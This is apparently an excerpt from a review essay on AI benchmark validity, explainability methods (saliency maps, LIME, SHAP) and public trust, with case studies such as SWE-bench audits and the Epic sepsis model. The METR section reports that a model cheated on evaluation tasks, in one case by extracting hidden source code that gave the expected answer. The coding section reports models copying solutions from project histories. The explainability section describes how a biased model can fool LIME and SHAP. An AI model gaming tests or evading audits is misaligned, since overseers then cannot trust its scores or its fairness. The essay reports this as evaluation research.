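Many benchmarks are meant to measure mathematical reasoning, so combining their scores should give a better estimate than any single score. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) found that earlier methods of combining scores mostly measured the size of the model. Kearns's method separates size from ability, and it predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than a method based on size. But if the answers to all the benchmarks are online, a model may have seen them in training, and the combined score will be too high as well.

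### What the coding audits found

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems that developers have widely used to compare models' programming ability. Each problem describes a fault in a real open-source program, which the model must repair. Hidden tests check whether the repair works.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's model o3 did not solve consistently. Experienced engineers found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. In one, the hidden tests require a function called "get_annotation", but the problem description never mentions that name. A model that fixes the bug but names the function something else fails the tests.

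The flawed problems number about 82, or 16 per cent of the benchmark. A model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score about 84 per cent, not far above the best score at the time, 80.9 per cent. The audit covered only problems that o3 tended to fail, so it was much better suited to finding tests that were too strict than ones that were too lenient.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers in training. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. For one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's chain of thought included a note that the parameter might have been added in a particular version of the software. OpenAI then probed models from three companies, and all of them could reproduce original repairs or details of the problem text. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced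 one repair when given only the problem's ID. Overly strict tests lower scores and leaked answers raise them, so a score can look plausible even if both have distorted it.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that one as well. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks to be broken, while a team of engineers put the number at 249. Some tests again required details that the instructions left out, and others checked so little that an incomplete repair could pass.

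The best pass rate on these tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. The higher rate means 587 passes, but by these counts only 482 to 531 of the tasks were sound, so the model with that score must have passed at least 56 broken tasks. It could have done so because a test was lenient, because it guessed an unstated requirement, or because it had seen the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding some models copying solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

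### One model, several scores

Even when the tasks are sound, testers have to decide what counts as success. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

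METR estimates a time horizon of about 11.3 hours if it counts these attempts as failures, 71 hours if it leaves them out, and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are also wide, running from 5 to 40 hours for the lowest estimate and from 13 to 11,400 hours for the middle one.

How testers count cheating can change a model's measured time horizon, which is the task length at which it succeeds 50 per cent of the time. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of the same length, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 50 per cent if the testers leave those attempts out, and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success. The same tasks could therefore be longer than the model's time horizon, equal to it, or shorter.

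Each way of handling an attempt in which the model cheated has a drawback. Counting it as a failure can underestimate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives credit for work that a user would reject. Excluding it left METR with no data on several of the longest tasks. METR doesn't regard any of the three resulting figures as robust, and all of them depend on the testers noticing the cheating. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

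The software around a model can change its score just as much. In the benchmark ARC-AGI-3, a system has to work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games by playing them. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two different harnesses, the programs that pass information between the model and the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with the other.

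With the standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations. The choice of harness affected the score more than the amount of reasoning did. With reasoning switched off, Astra scored 96.7 per cent on the other harness, well above its best result on the standard one.

Neither score is wrong. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models under equal conditions, and the other harness to see what a model can do with features its developer designed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had argued that the official harness understated the performance of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing scores from different harnesses causes confusion. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes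 a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which TNW had itself published. The 7.8 per cent came from the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7. That is still a large improvement, but Astra solved far fewer of the games than the comparison suggested.

### A sepsis alarm in use

Hospitals had several of these problems with a system that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals installed it. According to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

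*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reported an AUC of only 0.63 for the Epic Sepsis Model across 38,455 hospital stays. The model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic disputed the study, but a later meta-analysis of three studies found a similar AUC, 0.65.

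Part of the gap came from how each side defined sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but it identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients. The model may also have used a shortcut, because its inputs included antibiotics. Doctors often order antibiotics once they suspect an infection, so an alarm triggered by the order may tell them little they don't already know.

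Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022 that hospitals can adjust to their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. It beat the old version at all four, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92. But with the alarm threshold set to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, only 13 to 26 per cent of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far more or far fewer alarms than it expected.

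These results also depend on which patients are counted. Following Epic's advice, the study excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet. At the University of Michigan, these patients made up 30 per cent of the sepsis cases. If the study had counted them as missed, the share of cases caught there would have fallen from 60 to about 42 per cent.

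*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the counting method made a larger difference for the new version at another site. The AUC was 0.86 when the researchers counted each hospital stay once, but 0.62 when they counted every prediction the model made during the stay. Nurses and doctors receive alarms throughout a stay, so the second figure may better reflect their experience. When every prediction was counted, there were about 24 false alarms for every true one.

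An alarm can influence the outcome that researchers use to judge it. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* warns that alarms may have prompted doctors to order antibiotics and laboratory cultures. Researchers often treat these orders as signs of a suspected infection when they decide who had sepsis, so an alarm could make a patient more likely to be counted as a sepsis case, which would make the alarm look correct. In the study of the new version, the sepsis rate stayed the same after hospitals installed it, which suggests that any such effect was small.

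### Would better tests be enough?

A critic could reply that to prevent these failures we need better tests, not explanations. The sepsis model supports this view. Researchers discovered how badly the first version performed by checking its predictions against patients' records, without having to follow its calculation. They used the same method to show that the second version was better, although it combines many decision trees and is probably harder to follow. Gu and colleagues also want stress tests to become a routine part of evaluation.

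Tests can also narrow down the cause of a fault. Removing the images showed that GPT-5 had some other source of answers, and replacing the options suggested what it was. The researchers only needed to know that the questions were impossible to answer without the images, and didn't have to suspect a particular clue beforehand.

Such a test is harder to design when the clue is inside the material the system is supposed to use. Removing the whole picture would have shown that the horse classifier needed the picture, but not that it relied on the tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag because the heat maps highlighted it. Similarly, GPT-5.2's chain of thought gave OpenAI an early sign that the model had seen material related to the answers. In both cases, a further experiment confirmed the suspicion. Such experiments are necessary because an explanation can also lead people away from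 the fault, as the invented descriptions of missing X-rays show.

Explaining the model does little to reveal faults in the test. A perfect account of how a model repaired a program wouldn't show that the hidden tests required an unstated function name, unless somebody also read the tests. Similarly, Epic's reliance on billing codes was a choice about how to measure success, and so is METR's treatment of cheating. To find such problems, people need to know how the testers produced the score, including the definitions, exclusions and software they used.

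Both approaches could have helped with the first sepsis model. It was a form of logistic regression, the type of model whose weights the pneumonia researchers could read and correct. A doctor who saw antibiotics among its inputs could have questioned them before her hospital installed it. But the model was proprietary, and ContagionLive's *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Tool Raises Questions About Proprietary Tools* (2021) reports that the investigator behind the 2021 study wanted to better understand how such tools work inside. Even the full list of inputs, though, wouldn't have let the doctor work out that the model would miss two thirds of the patients with sepsis.

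## Do people lose confidence in systems that give no reasons?

A lack of explanation doesn't always stop people from using a system. Hundreds of hospitals installed Epic's sepsis model although it was proprietary. But people may still trust a system less when it gives no reasons. Some researchers test this by asking people how much they trust a system. Others show people the system's answers during a task and count how often people follow them. These two measures can disagree, and neither shows whether the system deserves trust.

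### What an accuracy figure does

People often trust a system that gives no reasons if they are told it is accurate. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) asked 1,994 people to predict the outcomes of 40 speed dates. For each date, participants read about the couple and guessed whether one of them wanted to see the other again, then saw a model's prediction, without reasons, and could change their guess. Some participants were told nothing about the model's accuracy, while others were told it had been right 60, 70, 90 or 95 per cent of the time on earlier data. Everyone saw the same predictions, so the model was equally good for every group.

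One of the measures of trust was how often participants gave in to the model:

switch fraction = disagreements in which the participant adopted the model's answer / all initial disagreements

If a participant first disagrees with the model about ten dates and adopts its answer for four of them, her switch fraction is 0.4.

Over the first 20 dates, participants who had been told an accuracy of 90 or 95 per cent switched more often than the others. Those told 60 or 70 per cent switched about as often as those given no figure. Stated accuracy accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation in switching, and self-reported trust followed a similar pattern. Paying some participants ten cents for each right answer made no detectable difference.

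Halfway through, participants saw their own score for the first 20 dates and the model's, which was always 80 per cent. After that, stated accuracy accounted for only a little over 1 per cent of the variation in switching.

In a second experiment, with 757 people, the model got either 55 or 100 per cent of the first 20 dates right. After the perfect score, participants still followed the model more if they had been told it was 90 per cent accurate than if they had been told 60, but after the poor score the difference was no longer detectable. A careful user should behave roughly this way. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time would get 11 or fewer out of 20 only about once in 17,000 attempts, so the poor score makes the claim of 90 per cent hard to believe. But it would get 16 or fewer about 13 per cent of the time, so the 80 per cent score in the first experiment left the claim plausible.

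In a third experiment, Yin and colleagues found that people told a model was 90 per cent accurate trusted it more than people told it was 50 per cent accurate, even after seeing it score poorly. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, used the same task but also displayed the model's confidence in each prediction. This changed how likely participants thought the model was to be right, but had no reliable effect on how often they followed it. Stated and observed accuracy affected both their beliefs and how often they followed the model. Rechkemmer and Yin suspect that people put too much weight on the observed score, which came from few cases. A score of 16 out of 20, for example, is compatible with a true accuracy from about 58 to 92 per cent.

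Even an accuracy figure no better than chance can increase trust. Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked people to spot fake hotel reviews with a model's help. Half the reviews in the collection were fake, so anyone could get about 50 per cent right by guessing. Yet participants who read that the model was about 50 per cent accurate followed it more often than those who saw no figure. The effect disappeared when the researchers added that this meant being right 5 out of 10 times. The model was actually 87 per cent accurate, so following it was a good idea, but participants couldn't have known that from the figure.

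### When people see a system fail

Confidence can drop sharply when people see a system make a mistake, an effect researchers call algorithm aversion. Yin and colleagues cite 2015 experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people stopped trusting an algorithm after seeing it err, even though it predicted better than people did. Dietvorst and colleagues later found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its predictions slightly. Rechkemmer and Yin mention evidence that an equal number of correct decisions doesn't fully restore the trust lost after wrong ones.

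The participants in the speed-dating experiments were more forgiving. They seem to have compared the model's score with their own and trusted the model more if it had done better, unless it fell far short of its stated accuracy. This may be because they saw only total scores, not individual mistakes, and had their own errors for comparison. People who see a machine's mistakes but not their own can easily overestimate how well they would have done.

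People sometimes prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's. Yin and colleagues cite work by Logg and others in which people trusted predictions about music and romance more when they believed the predictions came from an algorithm rather than a human expert.

When people lose trust in a system after watching it fail, the failure is enough to account for the loss. We can't infer that they would have kept their trust if the system had explained itself, though an explanation might soften their reaction, for example by showing that the case was unusual.

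### Adding an explanation to a system people can try

Researchers have to vary both accuracy and explanations to separate their effects. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) did this with three classifiers that labelled tweets as offensive or harmless. The classifiers were right about 97, 76 and 3 per cent of the time; the worst one had learned from examples with the labels reversed. Each participant saw 15 tweets with one classifier's labels. Some also saw a faithful explanation, which highlighted the words that had determined the label. Others saw randomly highlighted words or no highlighting.

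The table gives the average trust that participants reported on a questionnaire, where higher numbers mean more trust.

| Classifier's accuracy | No explanation | Faithful highlights | Random highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 3% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Accuracy affected reported trust the most. Explanations didn't increase it for any of the three classifiers, and people trusted the best classifier most when it came without explanations. Papenmeier and colleagues think the highlights disappointed people who expected human-like reasons, because even faithful highlights reflected statistical patterns.

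Participants who saw faithful highlights reported less trust in the best classifier than those who saw no explanation, but they adopted its mistakes more often. Participants had labelled the same tweets earlier without help, so the researchers could see when the classifier changed their minds. When it was wrong, participants with faithful highlights gave up a correct answer for its wrong one in 36 per cent of possible cases, compared with 6 per cent among participants without an explanation. These percentages are based on few cases, because this classifier made only about one mistake per participant and each group had roughly 30 people. Papenmeier and colleagues call their behavioural results ambiguous.

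Lai and Tan measured only behaviour, and they too found that explanations made people follow a model more. Participants followed its predictions 78.7 per cent of the time when they saw highlights on the words that mattered most to the model, and 73.4 per cent when the highlights were random. Both figures were significantly higher than the figure for predictions without highlights. The extra trust that random highlights produced can't have come from understanding the model.

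The difference between the two tasks may matter. Most people can tell whether a tweet is offensive, so they notice when the highlighted words make no sense. But they can hardly tell fake hotel reviews from real ones. Without help, Lai and Tan's participants were right only 51 per cent of the time, so they had little basis for rejecting an explanation.

Other experiments found no effect on behaviour. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports that people could predict the output of a simple, visible model more accurately, but did not follow it more closely. Rechkemmer and Yin describe a study of a system that recognised emotions in text, in which explanations affected trust only before people had used it. Stated accuracy similarly lost most of its influence once people had seen a score. People may rely on explanations and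 claimed accuracy mainly when they have no experience of the system.

### Imagined sentences and court rulings

Missing explanations reduce confidence more when people judge a system from a description. For *In AI We Trust?*, Ashoori and Weisz (2019) asked 320 people to read about two decisions that involved AI, one about a customer's meal plan and the other about a prison sentence. The descriptions varied in seven ways, including whether a person could examine the model and understand exactly why it had reached its decision. On a scale from 1 to 4, processes with an interpretable model scored 2.4 for trustworthiness, while those with a black box scored 2.1. The preference for interpretable models did not differ detectably between the meal and prison decisions.

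A promise of information about the model's training and testing had a slightly larger effect, raising the score from 2.0 to 2.4. The questionnaire's wording partly explains this result, because one of its four trustworthiness items was about whether the decision-maker needed more of that information. But the promise also raised ratings of how much people liked the process, from 1.9 to 2.4, and none of the items used for those ratings mentioned training or testing.

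The wording of the descriptions may have exaggerated both effects. Participants read that nobody could understand why the black box had reached its decision, which users of a real system might never consider. When information about training was missing, they read that none would be made available. One participant wrote that this "makes me think they are hiding something". People may distrust an organisation that withholds information more than they distrust a model that nobody can explain.

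ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a November 2026 press release, reports a larger effect. Researchers in Dublin asked 859 British adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some participants read how the AI worked, some read how it had reached its recommendation, and others got no explanation. On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable averaged 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60.

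The middle of a seven-point scale is 4, so explanations moved people from distrust to a roughly neutral position. That is a considerable change, though the headline makes it sound as if they came to trust the rulings. Explanations also lowered participants' intention to appeal, from 5.26 to 4.46 for those who had read about the AI in general and to 4.33 for those who had read how it reached its recommendation. A court should welcome this only if the appeals that people give up would have failed.

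The two kinds of explanation worked about equally well, which is surprising because someone who has lost a case presumably wants to know why. The researchers attribute 61 to 72 per cent of the link between explanations and trust to people's feeling that the court respected them, which may explain this result. If they are right, people may value an explanation partly as a courtesy, whatever they learn from it. An uninformative explanation could then increase trust almost as much as an informative one.

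The participants also had nothing at stake, and real litigants might react differently. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) reviewed evaluations of AI in the British justice system and found none that examined how an AI-assisted process affected the people whose cases went through it.

### What people say they want

When researchers ask people directly, most say that explanations are important. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 participants in total. Two of the studies used representative samples from the United States and Britain. Participants in those two rated how important it was that people could understand the AI in various applications, where 3 meant "moderately important" and 5 "extremely important". The average rating was 3.70 in the United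 States and 3.68 in Britain.

The ratings depended heavily on the application. In an earlier study in the series, the median rating was 5 for reviewing parole and 2 for organising pictures. Ratings did not differ significantly by whether the AI made the decision itself or only advised a person. In a further experiment that varied stakes and scarcity separately, people cared more about explanations when the stakes were high and when the system was allocating something scarce, such as vaccines.

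In several of these studies, participants rated how important an explanation was "even if it performs accurately", so they didn't have to give up anything to get one. When they had to trade accuracy against explanation, they put accuracy first, especially when stakes were high and when resources were scarce. These were the same conditions in which they had most wanted explanations. A patient may well want to know why a system recommends a treatment, but still prefer an unexplained system that is right more often.

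Other studies found similar results. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* consulted citizens' juries and concluded that the public may care less about explanations in health care than professionals often assume, especially when explanations reduce accuracy. Jurors who favoured explanations said explanations would help people learn, improve their prospects and find biases in the system. Yin and colleagues also describe an experiment by Kennedy and others in which people chose between invented models for predicting re-offending. Participants paid most attention to the amount of training data, who had made the algorithm and its stated accuracy, and less to whether the model was transparent.

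These results concern what people value, which is different from what they trust. A person can want an explanation and still trust a system that doesn't give one. But there is also evidence that opacity can put people off an accurate system. Nussberger and colleagues cite a study of a system that recommended jokes, in which people who found it opaque avoided relying on it even when they knew it was better than humans at predicting what people would find funny. Taste in jokes may be a special case, though, because people think of it as personal.

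### Ninety studies together

In the meta-analysis *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) combined the results of 90 studies. They found an average correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Squaring this correlation shows that explainability is associated with about 4% of the variation in trust.

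The effect could matter in practice even though it explains only about four per cent of the variation in trust. Suppose half of a group use a well-explained system, the other half use a poorly explained one, and half of the whole group trust the system they use. With a correlation of 0.196, about 60 per cent of those using the well-explained system would trust it, compared with about 40 per cent of those using the other.

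The results behind this average also differed widely between studies, and about 78 per cent of the variation was beyond what chance would produce. If the true correlation follows a bell curve across settings, the spread that Atf and Lewis report implies that it lies between about 0.01 and 0.38 in 95 per cent of them. The effect of explanations could therefore range from almost none to substantial depending on the setting, which fits the mixed results of the individual experiments.

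The data also have problems. Sixty of the studies measured trust with questionnaires, and the other 30 used qualitative methods such as interviews and observation. Atf and Lewis say they excluded qualitative studies that reported no statistics, so the 30 must have reported some. But Atf and Lewis don't explain how they derived correlations from interviews or observation. The 90 studies also covered very different kinds of explanation, from readable models to interactive dashboards.

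Even a reliable correlation wouldn't show that explanations cause trust. People who already like a system may be more willing to say they understand it. Papenmeier and colleagues cite an experiment by Cramer and others on an art recommender. People who felt they understood the system trusted it more, but making it more transparent had no demonstrable direct effect on trust.

### Has a lack of reasons eroded confidence?

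Most of these experiments compare separate groups at a single moment, so at best they show that people start out trusting an unexplained system less than an explained one. To show that people lose trust they once had, researchers would have to give two groups equally accurate systems, one with explanations and one without, and follow both groups for months.

The little evidence on how trust changes over time doesn't suggest that people gradually lose trust in a system because it gives no reasons. In the speed-dating experiments, the model never explained anything, but participants tended to trust it more after learning that it had done better than they had. In the study of the emotion system, explanations stopped affecting trust once people had used the system.

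Opinion surveys can show whether trust in AI is rising or falling, but not whether missing explanations are the cause. Respondents may have encountered more errors, read about an accident or begun to worry about their jobs. The group of users may also have changed. Suppose 200 programmers use an AI assistant in the first year and 160 of them, or 80 per cent, trust it. In the second year, their employers give the assistant to 400 more programmers, who had avoided it because they were sceptical, and 160 of these trust it. Surveyed trust falls from 80 to 53 per cent, although nobody has changed their mind.

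Falling trust in language models would be particularly hard to attribute to a lack of reasons, because users can usually ask for them. Users might distrust the reasons they get, but that is a different problem from not getting any. Most of the experiments here used classifiers that gave only a label or prediction, and Atf and Lewis also focused on systems other than generative AI.

The evidence that people have less confidence in systems that give no reasons is strongest for decisions about individuals, such as criminal sentences and court rulings, though it comes mainly from hypothetical cases. The claim is weakest where users can see how often a system is right, as weather forecasters can. A defendant or someone refused a loan sees only one decision and may never learn whether it was correct, so they have little basis for judging it except the reasons they get and their opinion of the institution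 that gives them.

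## Do explanations describe what the system really does?

A lender that uses a model nobody can understand needs a post-hoc method to explain why it refused a loan. Researchers have tested the most popular of these methods on models they already understood or had deliberately broken, and some of the explanations bore little relation to how the model worked.

### Saliency maps, LIME and SHAP

A saliency map is a heat map showing which parts of a picture mattered most to a model's output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the model's score for a label such as "bird" would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. For a model with two inputs and the formula 5x₁ + 2x₂, the gradient is (5, 2), so the map would show the first input as more important. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes several refinements. One multiplies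 each pixel's gradient by the pixel's own value. Another, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along a path from a baseline, such as an all-black picture, to the real one. A third, guided backpropagation, discards negative values as it works backwards through the network.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which works on any classifier because it needs only the classifier's outputs. To explain how a classifier labelled a message, LIME makes many copies of the message with random words missing and runs the classifier on each. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting the copies most like the original more heavily. The words with the largest weights are the explanation. For a photograph, LIME blanks out patches instead of words.

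Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism and got 94 per cent of held-out messages right. For one message, LIME gave large weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. In the training data, "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of messages, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. LIME had found a shortcut much like the rulers in the skin-lesion photographs.

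LIME can't express every reason, though. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", which no list of patches can explain. Blanking out a patch may not remove what it shows, either. *LIMEtree* (2020) re-examines a picture of a husky in snow and points out that replacing the snowy patches with their average colour leaves an off-white mosaic that still looks like snow. The output of a model that relied on snow might therefore hardly change. LIME also generates its altered copies at random, so two runs on the same case can give different explanations.

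SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, shares out the credit for an output among the input features. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, f(S) is the model's average output when only the features in the set S are known, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. This amounts to revealing the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging how much each one changes the output.

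Suppose a lender's model estimates the chance that an applicant will repay, using only whether her income is high or low and whether she already has a loan. The four possible combinations are equally common among applicants.

| | Has a loan | Has no loan |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 90% | 80% |
| Low income | 20% | 50% |

The average estimate is 60 per cent. One applicant, with a high income and a loan, has an estimate of 90. If we reveal her income first, the estimate rises by 25 to 85, the average of the top row, and revealing the loan then adds 5. If we reveal the loan first, the estimate falls by 5 to 55, the average of the left column, and revealing her income then adds 35. Averaging the two orders gives income a share of (25 + 35)/2 = 30 points and the loan a share of (5 − 5)/2 = 0. The shares add up to 30, the difference between her estimate and the average.

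Lundberg and Lee prove that only this way of dividing the credit meets three reasonable conditions, one being that the shares add up correctly. But the applicant may think the loan's zero means that the loan makes no difference, when in fact paying it off would lower her estimate from 90 to 80.

### Maps of a model that has learned nothing

Adebayo and colleagues devised a simple test for saliency maps. They replaced the numbers in a trained image classifier with random ones, layer by layer, until none of the learned numbers were left. A map that describes the model's calculation should change a great deal as this happens.

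Plain gradient maps did change, and so did those from GradCAM, which works on one of the network's last layers. Guided backpropagation and a variant called Guided GradCAM gave nearly the same maps throughout. Integrated Gradients was in between. The signs of its values became scrambled almost at once, but a person could still make out the bird in the map. This method multiplies gradients by the picture itself, so the bird's shape appears no matter what the network computes.

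A second test used networks trained on data with shuffled labels. These networks memorised the training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the handwritten digit in each picture, as if the network had learned to recognise it.

The maps also looked strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture without using any model. Some methods would draw the same outline of a bird for a network that recognises nothing, so a person who sees the outline may wrongly conclude that the model recognised the bird by its shape.

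*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued in response that the test's outcome depends on the task. If a picture contains only one object, a map has little else to highlight. In pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the right label, guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object and passed the test. Its failure on the original test therefore doesn't show that it is useless everywhere. But passing doesn't prove that a method is faithful, because researchers generally have no correct map to compare its output with.

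Even an accurate saliency map leaves out what the model does with the highlighted pixels. Rudin shows two essentially identical maps for a photograph of a husky, one giving the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute".

### Why credit does not predict the effect of a change

The explanation gave the applicant's loan no share of her estimate, even though the loan affected it. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this kind of mismatch is widespread. Their theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if the shares it gives the features add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a baseline, such as all the training cases. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up a separate effect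 for each feature, each feature's share depends only on that feature's effect.

Suppose someone wants to know whether raising an applicant's income a little would raise or lower her score, and has only the attribution to go on. The theorem limits how well any rule for reading the attribution can do:

guaranteed success rate when the score rises + guaranteed success rate when it falls ≤ 1

Tossing a coin already achieves ½ + ½ = 1. The attribution therefore can't guarantee anything better than guessing.

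The proof relies on a share depending on the whole baseline, which includes applicants very unlike this one. We can keep a model's behaviour near her fixed and change it elsewhere until income's share equals any number we choose. Income can therefore have the same share in two models that respond to a raise in opposite ways.

The theorem has two conditions. The baseline must include cases outside the range of changes the user is asking about, and the type of model must be flexible enough to behave differently near the applicant than further away. Neural networks generally meet the second condition, but linear models don't, and most attribution methods describe them correctly. For questions about a sufficiently small change in one input, the plain gradient can reliably show whether the output responds, while SHAP and Integrated Gradients may fail.

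A guarantee covers the worst case, so SHAP could still work well without one on the models people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this on eight datasets, training ten networks on each. They changed one feature at a time and compared the effect on the output with what the attributions suggested. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at predicting which direction of change would raise the output and whether the model was sensitive to the feature at all. Gradients and LIME could do better on tables of data, but on images every method was about as good as guessing. The image result may matter less in practice, because each feature was a single pixel and people usually ask about whole objects.

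They recommend the more direct approach of changing the input and running the model again. The lender can enter the applicant's details without the loan and see the estimate fall to 80. This requires access to the model and a specific question. Nobody will think to remove a watermark from an X-ray unless they suspect that it affects the model's reading, so a heat map can still be useful for suggesting what to try.

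Explanations that rank features by importance have a further problem when the features are correlated. In the greenhouse example, the light-only and water-only models fit the data equally well, but a ranking that puts light first is faithful only to the light-only model. A ranking that follows the model may reverse whenever the engineers retrain, while a fixed ranking will sometimes be wrong. The only other option is to leave the two features unranked, which makes the ranking incomplete. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a Lean proof that, in general, no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

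### Explanations that match the outputs but not the reasons

Some methods explain a whole model by building a simpler model that imitates it. Developers usually judge the simpler model by its fidelity, the share of cases in which it gives the same output as the original. But in the greenhouse, a simpler model that used only water would have perfect fidelity to an original that used only light.

Rudin thinks a simple model misled the news organisation ProPublica about COMPAS, the scoring system that American courts use. ProPublica fitted the model to COMPAS's scores, found that race helped to account for them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model can match the scores using race even if COMPAS doesn't use it. Rudin concludes that COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history.

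The opposite mistake can hide a bias. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, asked 47 law students which facts about a defendant a model should use in bail decisions. The students most often objected to race and gender, and most often wanted previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two facts the students wanted. They wrote it as a list of rules to show some participants how it really worked.

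Forty-one of the students each saw either the model's own rules or one of three imitations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What participants saw | Agreement with the model | Trusted the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Imitation with race, gender, jail and court record | 98.9% | 10% |
| Imitation with none of the four | 97.3% | 70% |
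| Imitation with jail and court record only | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten people, so the percentages are rough, but the difference between 9.1 and 88 per cent is far too large to be chance. Participants had also read a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. Their written reasons confirmed that they were mainly looking for race and gender.

These students applied a sensible standard to false information. If the imitation had described the model correctly, most people would agree that leaving out race counted in the model's favour. The students couldn't have detected the error from fidelity, because all three imitations agreed with the model at least 97 per cent of the time.

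LIME and SHAP can also conceal bias. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a dishonest developer could make a model that decides purely by race or gender and still receives innocuous explanations from both methods. A regulator who has reason to distrust a company therefore can't treat an innocuous explanation from these tools as evidence that the model is fair.

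### Using a model that people can read

Rudin argues that post-hoc explanations of a black box must be wrong somewhere. If an explanation matched the black box's calculation perfectly, people could use the explanation instead. If one explanation in ten is wrong and nobody knows which, people can't safely rely on any of them. This is one reason she prefers interpretable models.

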